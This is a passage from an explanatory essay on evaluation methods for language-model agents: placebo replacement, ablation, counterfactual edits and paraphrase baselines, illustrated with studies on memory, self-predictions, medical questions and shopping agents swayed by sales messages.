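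A placebo can also replace too little of the input. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) gave language models excerpts from US court decisions that cited an earlier case, and asked them to choose the correct legal holding from five options. When the researchers changed the earlier case's name to "Doe v. Roe", the models changed their answer 0.0% to 21.7% of the time. The rest of the excerpt remained and may have contained everything the models needed, so the result shows that they often didn't need the name, which is a much weaker finding than that they ignored the earlier case.

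As negative controls, the tester can rerun the agent with the original report and with a reworded version. Any change in these runs gives a baseline for judging the placebo's effect. The baseline is often above zero. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted agents during their reasoning and added a neutral sentence that named no action. The sentence changed the agent's preferred action in 9.6% of cases.

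*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) combines both kinds of control. Paraphrasing the evidence or adding irrelevant text should not change an agent's answer, but deleting a necessary fact or changing a value should. The paper's agent passed 92.21% of the paraphrase tests. For the purchasing agent, a suitable positive control is an audit report stating that the factory has permanently closed. If the agent approves the supplier as often as before, the altered report may not be reaching the model.

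A test can appear to work while missing some of the errors it is meant to catch, as Wang's benchmark shows. The benchmark includes a program that checks whether information from the future has reached a trading agent. The program randomizes all prices and headlines after a chosen date and looks for changes in what the agent saw before that date. Wang tested the program by planting 48 leaks, and it missed 12 of them. The agents made decisions only every fifth trading day, and in the 2026 data none of the chosen dates fell on a decision day, so the program missed leaks that lasted a single day. After Wang moved the dates to decision days, the program caught all 48.

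### An invented example with 400 suppliers

In this invented example, a company has 400 suppliers, 100 with damning audit reports and 300 with clean ones. A tester runs the purchasing agent on each supplier three times: once with the real report, once with another supplier's report assigned by random shuffle, and once with no report. The table shows the number of approvals, with suppliers grouped by their own audit result even when the agent read a different report.

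| Report in the file | Own audit damning (100) | Own audit clean (300) | All suppliers (400) | Gap between clean and damning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 50 (50.0%) | 230 (76.7%) | 280 (70.0%) | 26.7 points |
| Swapped | 69 (69.0%) | 203 (67.7%) | 272 (68.0%) | −1.3 points |
| None | – | – | 180 (45.0%) | – |

The presence effect is 68 − 45 = 23 points, and the average content effect is 70 − 68 = 2 points. From these two figures alone, a tester might conclude that including an audit report affects the agent's decisions but that the report's findings have almost no effect.

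That conclusion would be wrong. With real reports, the agent approved suppliers with clean audits far more often than those with damning ones. With swapped reports, the gap disappeared. The swap increased approvals by 19 among suppliers with damning audits, because most of them received a clean report, and reduced approvals by 27 among suppliers with clean audits. These changes nearly cancelled out, so total approvals fell by only eight, or 2 points.

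The average was bound to be a poor measure, because shuffling the reports does not change how many of them are damning. An agent that approves a supplier if the report is clean and rejects it otherwise would approve 300 suppliers both before and after the shuffle, so its average content effect would be zero even though the report determined every decision. More generally, if the probability of approval is the sum of one part that depends on the report and another that depends on the rest of the file, the expected number of approvals stays the same, because the shuffle gives each report to exactly one supplier. The expected number can change only if the two parts interact, for example if the agent overlooks a damning report when the price is low.

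The approval gap is a better measure:

aligned content effect = gap with real reports − gap with swapped reports = 26.7 − (−1.3) = 28.0 points

If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 13 to 43 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap with swapped reports also helps rule out confounding. If suppliers with damning audits also had worse delivery records, and the agent had been responding to those records, it would have kept rejecting those suppliers more often after the swap.

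The presence effect of 23 points may be partly due to what the swapped reports said. Three-quarters of them were clean, and favourable findings could have led the agent to approve more suppliers. To isolate the effect of having a report at all, the tester would need a placebo with no findings, such as a notice of the same length about how the auditors scheduled their visit.

### Matching the outcome to the content of the input

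As the example shows, the tester should classify each report before the runs by the decision it supports, and then measure whether the agent's decisions move in that direction. The tester cannot see this from an overall approval rate when some reports favour approval and others rejection.

*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) follows this approach with language models that predict the results of clinical trials. The researchers replaced the drug in each trial with an unrelated one, using the allergy drug loratadine in trials on heart and metabolic disease and the cholesterol drug ezetimibe in the others. They had registered three predictions in advance: the benefit forecast by the model would shrink, it would shrink more in trials that compared the drug with a placebo, and it would turn towards harm in trials that compared the drug with another active treatment. The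 results supported the first and third predictions and met one of two criteria for the second. This pattern is much stronger evidence that the model used the drug's identity than a mere change in its answers would be.

Another way to align the outcome is to select cases in which the correct decision changes. Sadhu and colleagues asked models whether a confidentiality agreement contained a particular obligation, then repeated the question with a different obligation. The correct answer is sometimes "no" to both, so a model that gives the same answer twice may have read the agreement properly. Across all 30 agreements, models changed their answer in 43.3% to 50.0% of cases, depending on the model. In the 12 cases where the correct answers differed, they changed it in 50.0% to 66.7%. The first range understated how much the models responded to the obligation, but the second is still below the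 100% that a model would score by always answering correctly. The second range is also imprecise because it is based on only 12 cases per model.

The outcome also has to be something that would change if the agent used the input. Wang's agents earned about as much with another company's headlines as with the right ones, but they may still have used the news. The headlines had almost no relation to the following week's returns, so an agent that followed them closely could expect to earn no more than one that ignored them. The agents' trades are a more direct measure of dependence than their profits.

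Changing an input can shift decisions in opposite directions on different requests, even when the test detects no average effect. Yao and colleagues found that changing the past decisions from "deny" to "approve" had no detectable average effect on Claude Opus 5.5, with an estimate of −3.6 points in one version of the test. Approvals rose for 11 requests and fell for 20. Each request had only three runs per condition, so some of these shifts must be random variation. More runs per request would show whether the model consistently follows past decisions in some cases and goes against them in others.

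The agent may also respond in the opposite direction from what the tester expects. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, an Airbnb guest asks for a refund because the hot water runs out after about ten minutes. The researchers showed DeepSeek three similar cases without their recorded decisions. The model approved the guest's request in none of six runs when the facts of those cases clearly justified a refund, such as a stay with no running water. It approved the request in all six runs when the facts clearly didn't justify one, such as a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. When the comparison cases were more serious, the model described the guest's problem as a "minor inconvenience".

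Across all requests, the six Claude and GPT models in the study showed the same tendency, with differences of 13 to 41 points. These models clearly depended on the past cases, but a one-sided test for decisions moving towards those cases would not have detected this. The tester should therefore state the expected direction in advance but still use a two-sided test, which can detect a change either way.

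## What does removing an input show, compared with replacing it by a placebo?

Many studies of agents have no placebo condition. The researchers use removal, also called ablation, in which they delete an input and compare the agent's decisions with and without it. The difference combines the presence effect with the content effect. In the invented example with 400 suppliers, a tester who only removed the reports would see approvals fall by 25 points but wouldn't know how much of the fall came from losing the auditors' findings.

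### Deleting inputs one at a time or at random

Agents usually read many inputs, and the tester may want to know which of them mattered. In leave-one-out deletion, the tester removes one input, runs the agent, then restores it and repeats this for each of the others. The inputs whose deletion changes the decision most get the highest scores. A file with 20 inputs needs 21 conditions, one with the complete file and 20 that each omit one input.

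This method fails when two inputs carry the same information. Suppose the file contains a damning audit report and an email from a colleague that repeats its findings. The agent rejects the supplier 90% of the time if it reads either or both, and 10% of the time if it reads neither. Deleting only one of them doesn't change the rejection rate, because the agent still reads the other. Both therefore score zero, although deleting them together would lower the rate by 80 percentage points.

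ContextCite, a method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this by deleting many pieces of text at once. It splits the text a model has read into sentences and makes dozens or hundreds of altered copies, dropping each sentence from each copy with a probability of one half. For each copy, it calculates how likely the model would be to give its original answer. It then fits a linear model that gives each sentence a weight, so that the weights of the sentences left in a copy add up to a prediction for that copy. A sentence gets a large weight if the answer became much less likely without it. The fit sets most weights to zero, on the assumption that an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

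In the example, the agent would reject the supplier 90% of the time when its copy included the audit report. Without the report, the rate would average 50%, because half of those copies would still include the email. The report and the email would therefore each get a weight of about 40 points. (ContextCite uses the logarithm of the odds instead of percentages, but the reasoning is the same.) Random deletion detects both documents, but a reader could not tell from the two weights that either document would have been enough by itself.

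### What else changes when an input disappears

Deleting the audit report removes the auditors' findings, which is the only change the tester wants to study. It also removes the report's form, including its heading and any sign that an audit took place. Deletion shortens the prompt and changes the positions of the remaining documents. It may also make the file look incomplete. If the agent's instructions mention an audit report, the agent may treat its absence as an error and reject the supplier, ask for the document or search for it.

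Machine-learning researchers call such an input off-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the inputs the model was trained on or receives in normal use. How an agent handles a file with a gap in it may be a poor guide to how it handles a complete one. Random deletion makes this problem worse, because every copy is missing about half of the text.

The same problem arose earlier with image classifiers, since a photograph with some pixels blanked out is unlike ordinary photographs, so Hooker and colleagues (2019) retrained the classifier on the altered images before measuring its accuracy. Testers can rarely retrain the model behind an agent, and a retrained model would not be the one they wanted to test.

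An easier remedy is to delete other inputs for comparison, as in the study of violent video, where hiding randomly chosen observations changed very few decisions. This controls for the shorter prompt but not for the absence of a document the agent expects to find, which is a reason to put something in the document's place.

### Agents with a memory of earlier tasks

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares removal with several kinds of replacement. It studies agents that save information from earlier tasks and read the relevant parts before starting a new one, while the underlying model stays the same. Some of this information is raw experience, a step-by-step record of a task the agent completed successfully. The rest is condensed experience, short lessons such as advice to look up a person's exact name when search results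 are ambiguous.

The experiments covered four memory systems, 13 models and nine sets of tasks, including web browsing, simulated household chores, competition mathematics and factual questions. One system, ExpeL, collects its experience in advance. Dynamic Cheatsheet and ReasoningBank update their memories as the agent works, and G-Memory does the same for teams of agents. Besides removing a whole section of the memory, the researchers altered it in five ways:

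- **Empty:** they kept the heading that introduces the records or lessons but left nothing beneath it.
- **Shuffled:** they put the steps of each raw record in random order.
- **Corrupted:** they damaged the lessons, for example by replacing some of the words with error markers.
- **Irrelevant:** they substituted records of unrelated tasks, or lessons such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion."
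- **Filler:** they replaced the lessons with strings of meaningless symbols.

ReasoningBank provides the clearest comparison because it stores only lessons, so the agent has no raw records to use instead. Its developers had tested this memory by removing it. Google Research's *ReasoningBank* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash agents with the memory outperformed those without any memory by 8.3% on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites.

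Zhao and colleagues used the same model and also found that removing the lessons lowered success in all four groups of WebArena tasks. But success hardly fell when they corrupted the lessons or replaced them with irrelevant text or filler, and in some cases it rose slightly. Two Qwen3 models and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly insensitive to the lessons' content. The content therefore seems to explain little of the lessons' benefit. The researchers suggest that the agents responded to superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text, but they did not establish how this would help an agent complete a task.

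Replacing raw records reduced G-Memory's performance much more than replacing lessons. A team of agents based on Qwen3-235B completed 78.4% of 134 household tasks with its normal memory. When the researchers replaced the lessons with filler, it completed 77.6%, one task fewer. When they instead replaced a set of prepared raw records with irrelevant ones, it completed 47.8%, 41 tasks fewer than with its normal memory.

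Neither figure establishes how much the agents depended on the content. With 134 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the filler extends about 10 points either side of the estimate if we treat the runs as independent, so the lessons may have mattered more than the loss of one task suggests. The effect of the irrelevant records may overstate that dependence, because a bad example can mislead an agent. In the paper's illustration, taken from ExpeL, the irrelevant record starts with a question about where Clara Novello's father was born, then shows searches for two mathematicians and ends with the answer "yes". An agent that imitated this record could do worse than an agent with no record.

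Removing the real records shows whether they were useful. With ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, removing the raw records also lowered success substantially on most tasks, so the evidence for their value does not come only from comparing them with misleading ones.

On some tasks, neither kind of experience made a clear difference. Qwen3-32B with ExpeL answered 62 of 100 questions correctly in one set that required combining several facts, and 48 of 100 in another. With the records or lessons altered in seven ways, it answered 63 to 65 correctly in the first set and 43 to 47 in the second. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the knowledge the model had gained in training, which left little for the memory to add. A placebo test on such questions cannot show whether the agent would use its memory when it needed to.

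The researchers also estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the Qwen3 models by calculating how much a small change in the numbers that represent its words would affect the output. The lessons had little influence by this measure. When the researchers deleted the lessons but kept the heading above them, the score for that part of the prompt rose in the early and middle layers. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the model at first treats an empty slot as potentially informative. If so, deleting the lessons can itself affect the model, even when the heading stays. However, the score is an average over the words in each part of the prompt, so it may have risen only because the heading was all that was left to average.

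### When success stays the same but decisions change

Zhao and colleagues define the faithful use of experience by its effect on the agent's behaviour, but they mainly measure task success. The success rate can stay constant while decisions change. A team that completes 105 of 134 tasks fails 29. If it failed 29 different tasks after the researchers altered its memory, 58 outcomes would have changed but the success rate would be the same. The agent's actions could change even more, since there are often several ways to complete a task.

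The paper itself includes cases in which lessons seem to have changed what an agent did. In one, a customer asked how much they would be refunded for a cancelled order, including the shipping fee. The agent had read a lesson that advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. It mentioned this lesson in its reasoning, did not open the details and gave an answer that the evaluator marked wrong. Without the lessons, the agent opened the details of a different order and gave the correct refund of $365.42, but one pair of runs cannot prove that the lesson caused the failure.

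A more direct test would pause the agent on the page where the lesson applies, show it the real lesson, a placebo lesson or one with the opposite advice, and measure how often it opens the order's details in each case.

### Predictions that an agent writes for itself

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) grades individual decisions in this way to test a popular technique in which an agent predicts the result of each possible action before choosing one. WebDreamer, an earlier system of this kind, raised the success rate of a web-browsing agent from 26% to 37%. Its developers credited the improvement to the model's ability to predict what a website would do next, partly because performance fell when they removed the predictions. But Chen and Chen point out that removing a prediction also removes the text that describes the action.

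Their experiment used 1,590 decisions from simulated household games. At each decision, the agent had four actions to choose from, one of which could not work in the current situation. A language model wrote a short note about each action, then rated every action from 1 to 9 after reading its note. The agent chose the action with the highest rating. The researchers knew which choice was best because a planning program could calculate the shortest solution from any state. An agent choosing at random would have been right about 26% of the time.

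Without notes, Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly in 67.7% of decisions, and Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B each chose correctly in 85.3%. The table shows how each kind of note changed these rates, in percentage points.

| Note about each action | Ingredient that the comparison isolates | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text as long as the prediction | Amount of text | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
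| What the action is meant to achieve | A description of the action without a predicted result | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| The model's own prediction | The predicted result | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Own predictions, shuffled among the actions | The match between prediction and action | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| True result | Everything the agent would really see next | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |
| True result with newly visible objects hidden | Whether the action works and what it changes | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
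| True results, shuffled among the actions | The match between true result and action | −11.5 | −10.8 | −11.1 |
| True result with success and failure reversed | Whether the agent responds to the reported outcome | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |

Shuffling or reversing the notes changed how well the models chose, which shows that the models did not ignore their own predictions. A tester who only removed the predictions would have found almost no effect and might have wrongly concluded that the models ignored them.

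For example, in one of Llama's decisions, the agent was standing next to a bin with a CD in it, and its task was to look at the CD under a desk lamp. Without notes, Llama rated taking the CD at 7.34 and going to the bin at 6.82. In its own note on going to the bin, Llama wrongly described arriving there and finding the CD, which raised the rating of that useless move to 7.47, above the rating for taking the CD. When the note gave the true result, that nothing happens, the rating fell to 5.04.

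Chen and Chen found two reasons why the predictions did not help on average. Llama was bad at predicting failure and described 86% of the impossible actions as successful. Qwen and Gemma did so for only about a quarter, but they tended to predict failure for actions they would have rated lowest anyway. Notes were more useful when they contained knowledge the reader lacked. When Llama read Qwen's predictions instead of its own, its accuracy was 5.0 points higher than without notes.

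Replacing the predictions with a placebo would also have missed the dependence. The generic text is the closest thing to a placebo in this experiment, and the models chose about as accurately with it as with their own predictions. The shuffled notes revealed the dependence because they contained false claims about the actions. This makes them closer to counterfactual edits than to placebos, even though the researchers made them by rearranging existing text.

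Removal gave a different result when the agents played whole games. Qwen completed 81.3% of 134 games without notes and 90.3% with its own predictions, slightly more than the 88.8% it completed with the true results. Notes that only repeated what the agent had already seen in each place raised the success rate to 87.3%, so two-thirds of the nine-point gain could be achieved without predictions. When the agent followed a prediction that the object it needed was in a place it had not yet visited, the object was there only 32% of the time.

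Chen and Chen conclude that the notes helped mainly by reminding the model, when it had to choose, of what it already knew. The evidence comes largely from Qwen. Gemma's success rate rose from 70.9% to 76.9% with its own predictions, but only to 72.4% with reminders, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. They also did not test generic text in whole games, so they cannot say how much any note would have helped there. Shuffled predictions lowered Qwen's success rate to 76.1%, so the amount of text cannot fully explain the benefit, but the drop also reflects the harm done by false notes.

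### Reading an abstract or remembering the trial

Removing an input can also show what a model can answer without it. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch, Koechli and colleagues used removal to test whether models' answers about cancer trials came from the trial summaries or from results learned in training. They gave three models information about 250 randomized trials published between 2005 and 2023, and asked whether each trial had met its primary endpoint, the main goal its investigators had set. Of the 250 trials, 58.4% had met it.

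GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 were right 96% to 97% of the time when given the title and abstract. With the title alone, they were right 82%, 88% and 79% of the time, respectively. When the researchers supplied only the article's DOI, a code that identifies it in databases, accuracy fell to 67% for GPT-5.2 and 63% for the other two.

All three models got some information from the code, since each said yes more often for the trials that had succeeded. GPT-5.2 said yes for 76% of the successful trials and 45% of the others, Gemini for 55% and 25%, and Claude for 63% and 37%. Guesses unrelated to the result would have given two similar percentages for each model. This comparison is a better check than setting the 63% score against the 58.4% that a program would get by always answering yes, because the models did not always answer yes.

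That information may not have been a memory of the trial. A DOI can indicate the publisher, journal and year, and prestigious journals may be more likely to publish successful trials. Windisch and colleagues propose two placebos that would help distinguish these explanations: the DOI of a different trial, and an invented DOI with the same publisher code and year. If a model did equally well with an invented DOI, it could not be relying on a memory of the particular article.

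The models could often guess the result without the abstract, so removing it lowered accuracy by only 8 to 18 points. When they had the abstract, though, they relied on it almost completely. Windisch and colleagues tested this by editing each abstract to report the opposite result, changing as little else as possible. The models followed the edited text in 96% to 99% of cases.

Adding the original DOI to the edited abstract did not change GPT-5.2's accuracy and lowered that of Gemini and Claude by about one percentage point (two or three trials) each. A change this small could easily be random variation, since the researchers did not fix the random seed.

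These edits were a favourable test for the models because an abstract usually states the result prominently. The researchers note that models may do worse with incomplete or subtly contradictory evidence. The edits may also have introduced unusual wording that influenced the answers.

### Choosing between removal, placebos and edits

Removal tests are easy to run, but using them to decide which inputs deserve a closer look would be risky, because an input that has little effect when removed can still change a decision when its content changes. Chen and Chen's models responded strongly to false notes even though removing their own notes had made almost no difference, and the cancer-trial models could partly make up for a missing abstract.

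The table compares the three methods. Each of them needs repeated runs, so the costs shown are those of preparing the inputs.

| Method | What it identifies | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | The total effect of having the input rather than a file without it | Low: delete the input | Whether content or mere presence mattered; dependence on an input that the agent can replace from memory or from another document |
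| Placebo replacement | The effect of the content when form, length and apparent source stay the same | Medium: find or write a substitute and check that it is irrelevant | Dependence on content that repeats what the agent already knows; changes that cancel out in an average |
| Counterfactual edit | Whether the decision follows a particular fact | High: know which fact matters, change every mention of it and keep the document coherent | Use of the rest of the document; whether the agent reacted to the new fact or to the wording of the edit |

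## How much of the effect of changing an input comes from the edit itself?

A counterfactual edit changes one fact in an input and leaves the rest alone. For the purchasing agent, a tester could change "no serious safety defects" in the audit report to "three serious safety defects" and run the agent again. The tester then knows which way the decision should move, which is often unclear after deleting the report or replacing it with a placebo. Here, the agent should reject the supplier more often. If its decisions change equally in both directions, it is not following the audit's findings.

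### Reversing the evidence in a data file

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, made edits of this kind for agents that analyse biological data. Each of their 18 main questions came with a file recording the activity of genes in individual cells and a list of possible answers. They made three kinds of altered file:

- **Null:** they rearranged the cells and genes and renamed identifiers, so the data still supported the same answer.
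- **Withdrawn:** they removed the evidence for the answer, for example by deleting the gene in question.
- **Reversed:** they made the data support a different answer, for example by moving a gene's activity to another type of cell.

For each question, they chose in advance a statistic that shows which answer the data support, and recalculated it on every file to confirm that the edit had worked. They also passed all the files, including the originals, through the same program. During development, one agent had detected an edit from a file name left in a compressed file's header.

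The agents' answers agreed 98% of the time after null edits, the same rate as when the agents were rerun on the original file. Editing a file therefore had almost no effect by itself, so Zhang and Li could attribute larger changes in the answers to the evidence.

Those changes were smaller than the agents' accuracy would suggest. Agents based on three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data, but followed the reversed data in only 61% of runs. They mostly didn't need the data, since they answered 83% of the questions correctly without it. In one run, an agent had to name the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. It noticed that PECAM1 was missing from the file and chose it anyway as "the only option left". In just 41% of cases, an agent answered correctly, reacted to the missing evidence and followed the reversed evidence.

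To find out why, Zhang and Li replaced all the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes, in both the data and the text. The share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, while accuracy on the original data barely changed. The agents could evidently analyse the data, but their prior knowledge of the genes seems to have kept them from following it in some runs. In most of the runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict with established biology, which might lead a scientist to distrust the data too.

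### Changing one fact in a written document

A clean edit is harder to make in a written document, because the tester can only change a fact by changing words. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every such edit is a compound treatment, meaning it combines the intended change with incidental ones. To change a patient's gender, for example, a tester might replace "he" with "she" throughout or add a line stating the patient's gender. Researchers who speak of "the effect of gender" assume that all these versions have the same effect, an assumption known as treatment variation irrelevance. If a model also responds to the wording, the versions have different effects and there is no single effect to measure.

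The edit to the audit report also changes more than the finding. It introduces a number and may contradict a later sentence that recommends the factory. The agent might then reject the supplier because the report no longer makes sense.

A new fact can also change what readers believe about other things. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that describing an imaginary country as "a democracy" affects where people think it is. The purchasing agent might take a damning audit as a sign that the factory will deliver late. This matters if testers want to know how much weight the agent gives to safety, but it matters less if they only want to know whether the audit affected the decision, since drawing an inference from the audit is one way of using it.

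### Patient gender in medical exam questions

Yang and colleagues propose to measure how much a model's answers change when the wording changes but the meaning does not, and to compare that with the effect of the edit:

excess change = change after the edit − change after a paraphrase of similar size

One placebo test used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical exam questions, after excluding those in which the patient's gender was clinically relevant. Swapping the gender changed the answers of a small, 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 14.9% of cases, while paraphrasing one randomly chosen sentence changed them in 14.1%. The difference of 0.8 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias.

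Gender may still have had an effect in this experiment. If we treat the two rates as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 4 points. For a larger, 70-billion-parameter version of the model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%. That 1.4-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but a researcher who reported only the 7.4% would have greatly overstated the effect of gender.

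### Matching the amount of rewording

The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit does. Yang and colleagues first calculate the share of tokens that the edit changes. They then ask GPT-5.2 to reword the original text, keeping its meaning and changing the same share of tokens to within half a percentage point. If no version meets the target after 50 attempts, they normally use the closest one that changes less text than the edit.

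For example, one patient asks whether to worry about arm pain after sneezing. The message is 58 tokens long, and swapping the patient's gender changes one of them. The matched paraphrase also changes one token, turning "somewhat intense" into "fairly intense".

Models change their answers more often when more of the text is different. The researchers tested this on 100 patient cases with paraphrases that changed between 5% and 60% of the tokens. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B whether the patient could manage at home, its answer changed in about 6% of cases with the lightest rewording and 14% with the heaviest. When they asked whether the patient should visit a clinic, the rate rose from 5% to 13%. If a tester compared a one-word edit with a paraphrase that rewrote the whole text, the paraphrase could change enough answers to hide a real effect of the edit. A long edit compared with a one-word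 paraphrase could seem to have an effect that any rewrite of that length would have had.

Two edits that change the same amount of text do not necessarily change equally important words. In the sneezing example, the gender swap leaves the symptoms unchanged, while the paraphrase changes a word that describes how bad the pain is. A model could reasonably respond more to the paraphrase.

### Gender and tone in patients' messages

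The cases in that test came from *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which had reached a different conclusion without a paraphrase baseline. The study edited descriptions of patients in four ways that should not affect their treatment: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language such as "maybe", or adding expressive language such as "wow" and "really". Four language models and 36 medical students then judged whether each patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed tests or other medical resources. The study concluded that the models were more sensitive than the students to gender and style.

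Yang and colleagues repeated the model part of this experiment with two Llama 3.1 models and added matched paraphrases. They ran 120 tests, covering four edits, three questions, two models and five ways of measuring the change in answers. After they corrected for the number of tests, an edit changed the answers significantly more than its paraphrase in only five. All five involved the expressive-language edit and the smaller model. In one, the edit changed the model's answer about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. Neither gender edit had a significant effect in any test.

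These results weaken the claim that the models responded to gender in particular. They do not settle whether models are more sensitive than medical students, because Yang and colleagues did not give the paraphrases to any students.

The choice of baseline also affects the conclusion. The researchers tried a simpler baseline than the paraphrase, adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." to the original text. Compared with this baseline, the uncertain and expressive edits had significant effects on several questions, while the gender edits still had none. But the uncertain and expressive edits typically changed more than half of the tokens, far more than adding one sentence does, so part of their apparent effect may come from the amount of rewriting.

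Rerunning the model on the original text gives a third possible baseline, which measures only the random variation in its answers. Yang and colleagues collected ten answers to each version and examined every combination of edit, question and model. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit changed the answers more than random variation would explain. In 12 of those 14, its effect was not significantly larger than the paraphrase's, so a tester who had only rerun the model might have reported 12 more effects of gender or tone.

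The two comparisons used different statistics, and the paraphrase test is more demanding, so some of the 12 may have dropped out for that reason. The researchers did not try to find out how many.

### Checking that the method can detect an effect

A test that rejects so many apparent effects could be too strict to detect real ones, so Yang and colleagues ran a positive control. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two Llama models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, 84 and 96 percentage points more often than after the paraphrase.

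A negative control kept the question the same but made the patient one year older. For the smaller model, this edit had no significant effect on four of the five measures and a borderline effect on the fifth (p = 0.046).

The positive control was very easy to pass, so it says little about whether the method can detect small effects. A second experiment is more informative on this point. The researchers took 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, swapped the gender in each and asked two Qwen3 models to identify the person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, and the result was far too consistent to be due to chance. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and a fall of 0.5 would lower a probability of 50% to about 38%.)

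This bias seldom changed the larger model's answer, because the model was usually almost certain of the profession. The gender swap changed its answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. A tester who saw only the answers and not the probabilities might have considered the effect negligible. That could be a mistake if the model were used on cases where the decision was close.

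### Paraphrases that change the meaning

Yang and colleagues accept the objection that a paraphrase may change the meaning. In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 had to rewrite a patient's message at length to match the expressive version of the sneezing message. The rewrite describes the pain as "more of an ache than a sharp stab", which the patient never said, and adds a question about whether the problem is urgent. A doctor might well give different advice after reading it.

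When paraphrasing alone changes a model's answers, it raises the baseline that an edit's effect must exceed, which makes the test conservative. In one comparison, the paraphrases changed the larger Llama model's answers about visiting a clinic 10 percentage points more often than the uncertain language did. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret a null result only as a failure to distinguish the edit from the paraphrase.

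A conservative test is less likely to find bias in a model that has none, but it is also more likely to miss that an agent used the evidence it cited, as is a small or noisy test. For example, if a paraphrase accidentally changes an audit report's meaning, the agent's real use of the findings could look like ordinary sensitivity to wording.

A baseline can also hide an effect if the tester counts changed answers without recording their direction. Suppose rewording the audit report changes the purchasing agent's decision on 14 of 100 suppliers, seven to approval and seven to rejection. Making the findings worse changes 15 decisions, 13 to rejection and two to approval. The flip rates of 14% and 15% are almost the same, but making the findings worse produced a net increase of 11 rejections, while rewording produced none. If both directions were equally likely, a split as uneven as 13 to two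 would occur less than once in 100 such experiments.

This possibility makes another null result from Yang and colleagues harder to interpret. They re-examined DiscrimEval, a set of decision scenarios that vary the race, gender and age of the person concerned. Changing the person from white to Black raised the log-odds of a favourable "yes" from Llama 3.1 70B by an average of 1.00, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 73%. None of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase on any of the five measures. But those measures do not record whether answers moved towards "yes" or "no". If the paraphrases moved answers in both directions and the change of race moved them mostly in one, the comparison could miss a real effect. Yang and colleagues recommend a directional analysis when the tester predicts a direction, as they did for the biographies.

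### Sales messages on shopping pages

Another way to deal with a compound treatment is to make the change in several ways and see whether the effect is similar each time. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, did this with ABxLab, a program that alters web pages before an agent sees them. The agent had two product pages open and had to put the better product in its cart. In some runs, ABxLab added one of ten messages below a product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!"

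The researchers tested 17 models in more than 80,000 runs. They used ordinary pairs of similar products, pairs with equal customer ratings, and pairs with equal ratings whose prices they had also made equal. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the probability of choosing a product.

| Model | Sales message, ordinary pairs | Sales message, equal ratings and prices | Lower price, equal ratings | Originally lower price, after the prices were made equal |
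|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 55.9 | 20.4 (not significant) | −10.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 55.8 | 75.1 | −3.6 (not significant) |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 53.3 | 75.5 | −9.0 (not significant) |
| o3 | 7.7 | 48.4 | 83.3 | −11.7 (not significant) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 (not significant) | 9.7 | 93.2 | −4.6 (not significant) |

The last two columns separate the effect of price from the effects of a product's other features. A cheaper product might also have a different brand or a shorter description, and an agent could be responding to those. When the program displayed the same price for both products, the one that had been cheaper lost its advantage, although its other features were unchanged. The agents had therefore been responding to the price itself.

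Averaged across models, the effect of the messages ranged from almost nothing to more than 50 points, depending on their wording. The strongest message called the product the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. An experiment with only one message could not have reliably estimated how expert recommendations affect these agents.

Cherep and colleagues did not include a neutral message, so they cannot say how much of the effect came from merely adding a sentence. Two results suggest the content mattered. Unfavourable messages, such as one saying the product could not be returned, made the agents choose the other product more often. In a separate experiment with six models, the messages lost nearly all their effect when the instructions said the user did not trust expert recommendations.

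It is less clear that the agents should have ignored the messages. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a good reason to choose a product, but "best seller" is a weaker one because a seller can say it about almost anything. Among 30 people who chose between the ordinary pairs, the messages raised the probability of choosing a product by 9.9 percentage points. The effect was larger in eight of the 17 models and smaller in the other nine. The messages affected the agents most when ratings and prices were equal and there was little else to base a choice on, but the researchers did not test people under those conditions.

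### Implausible evidence from medical trials

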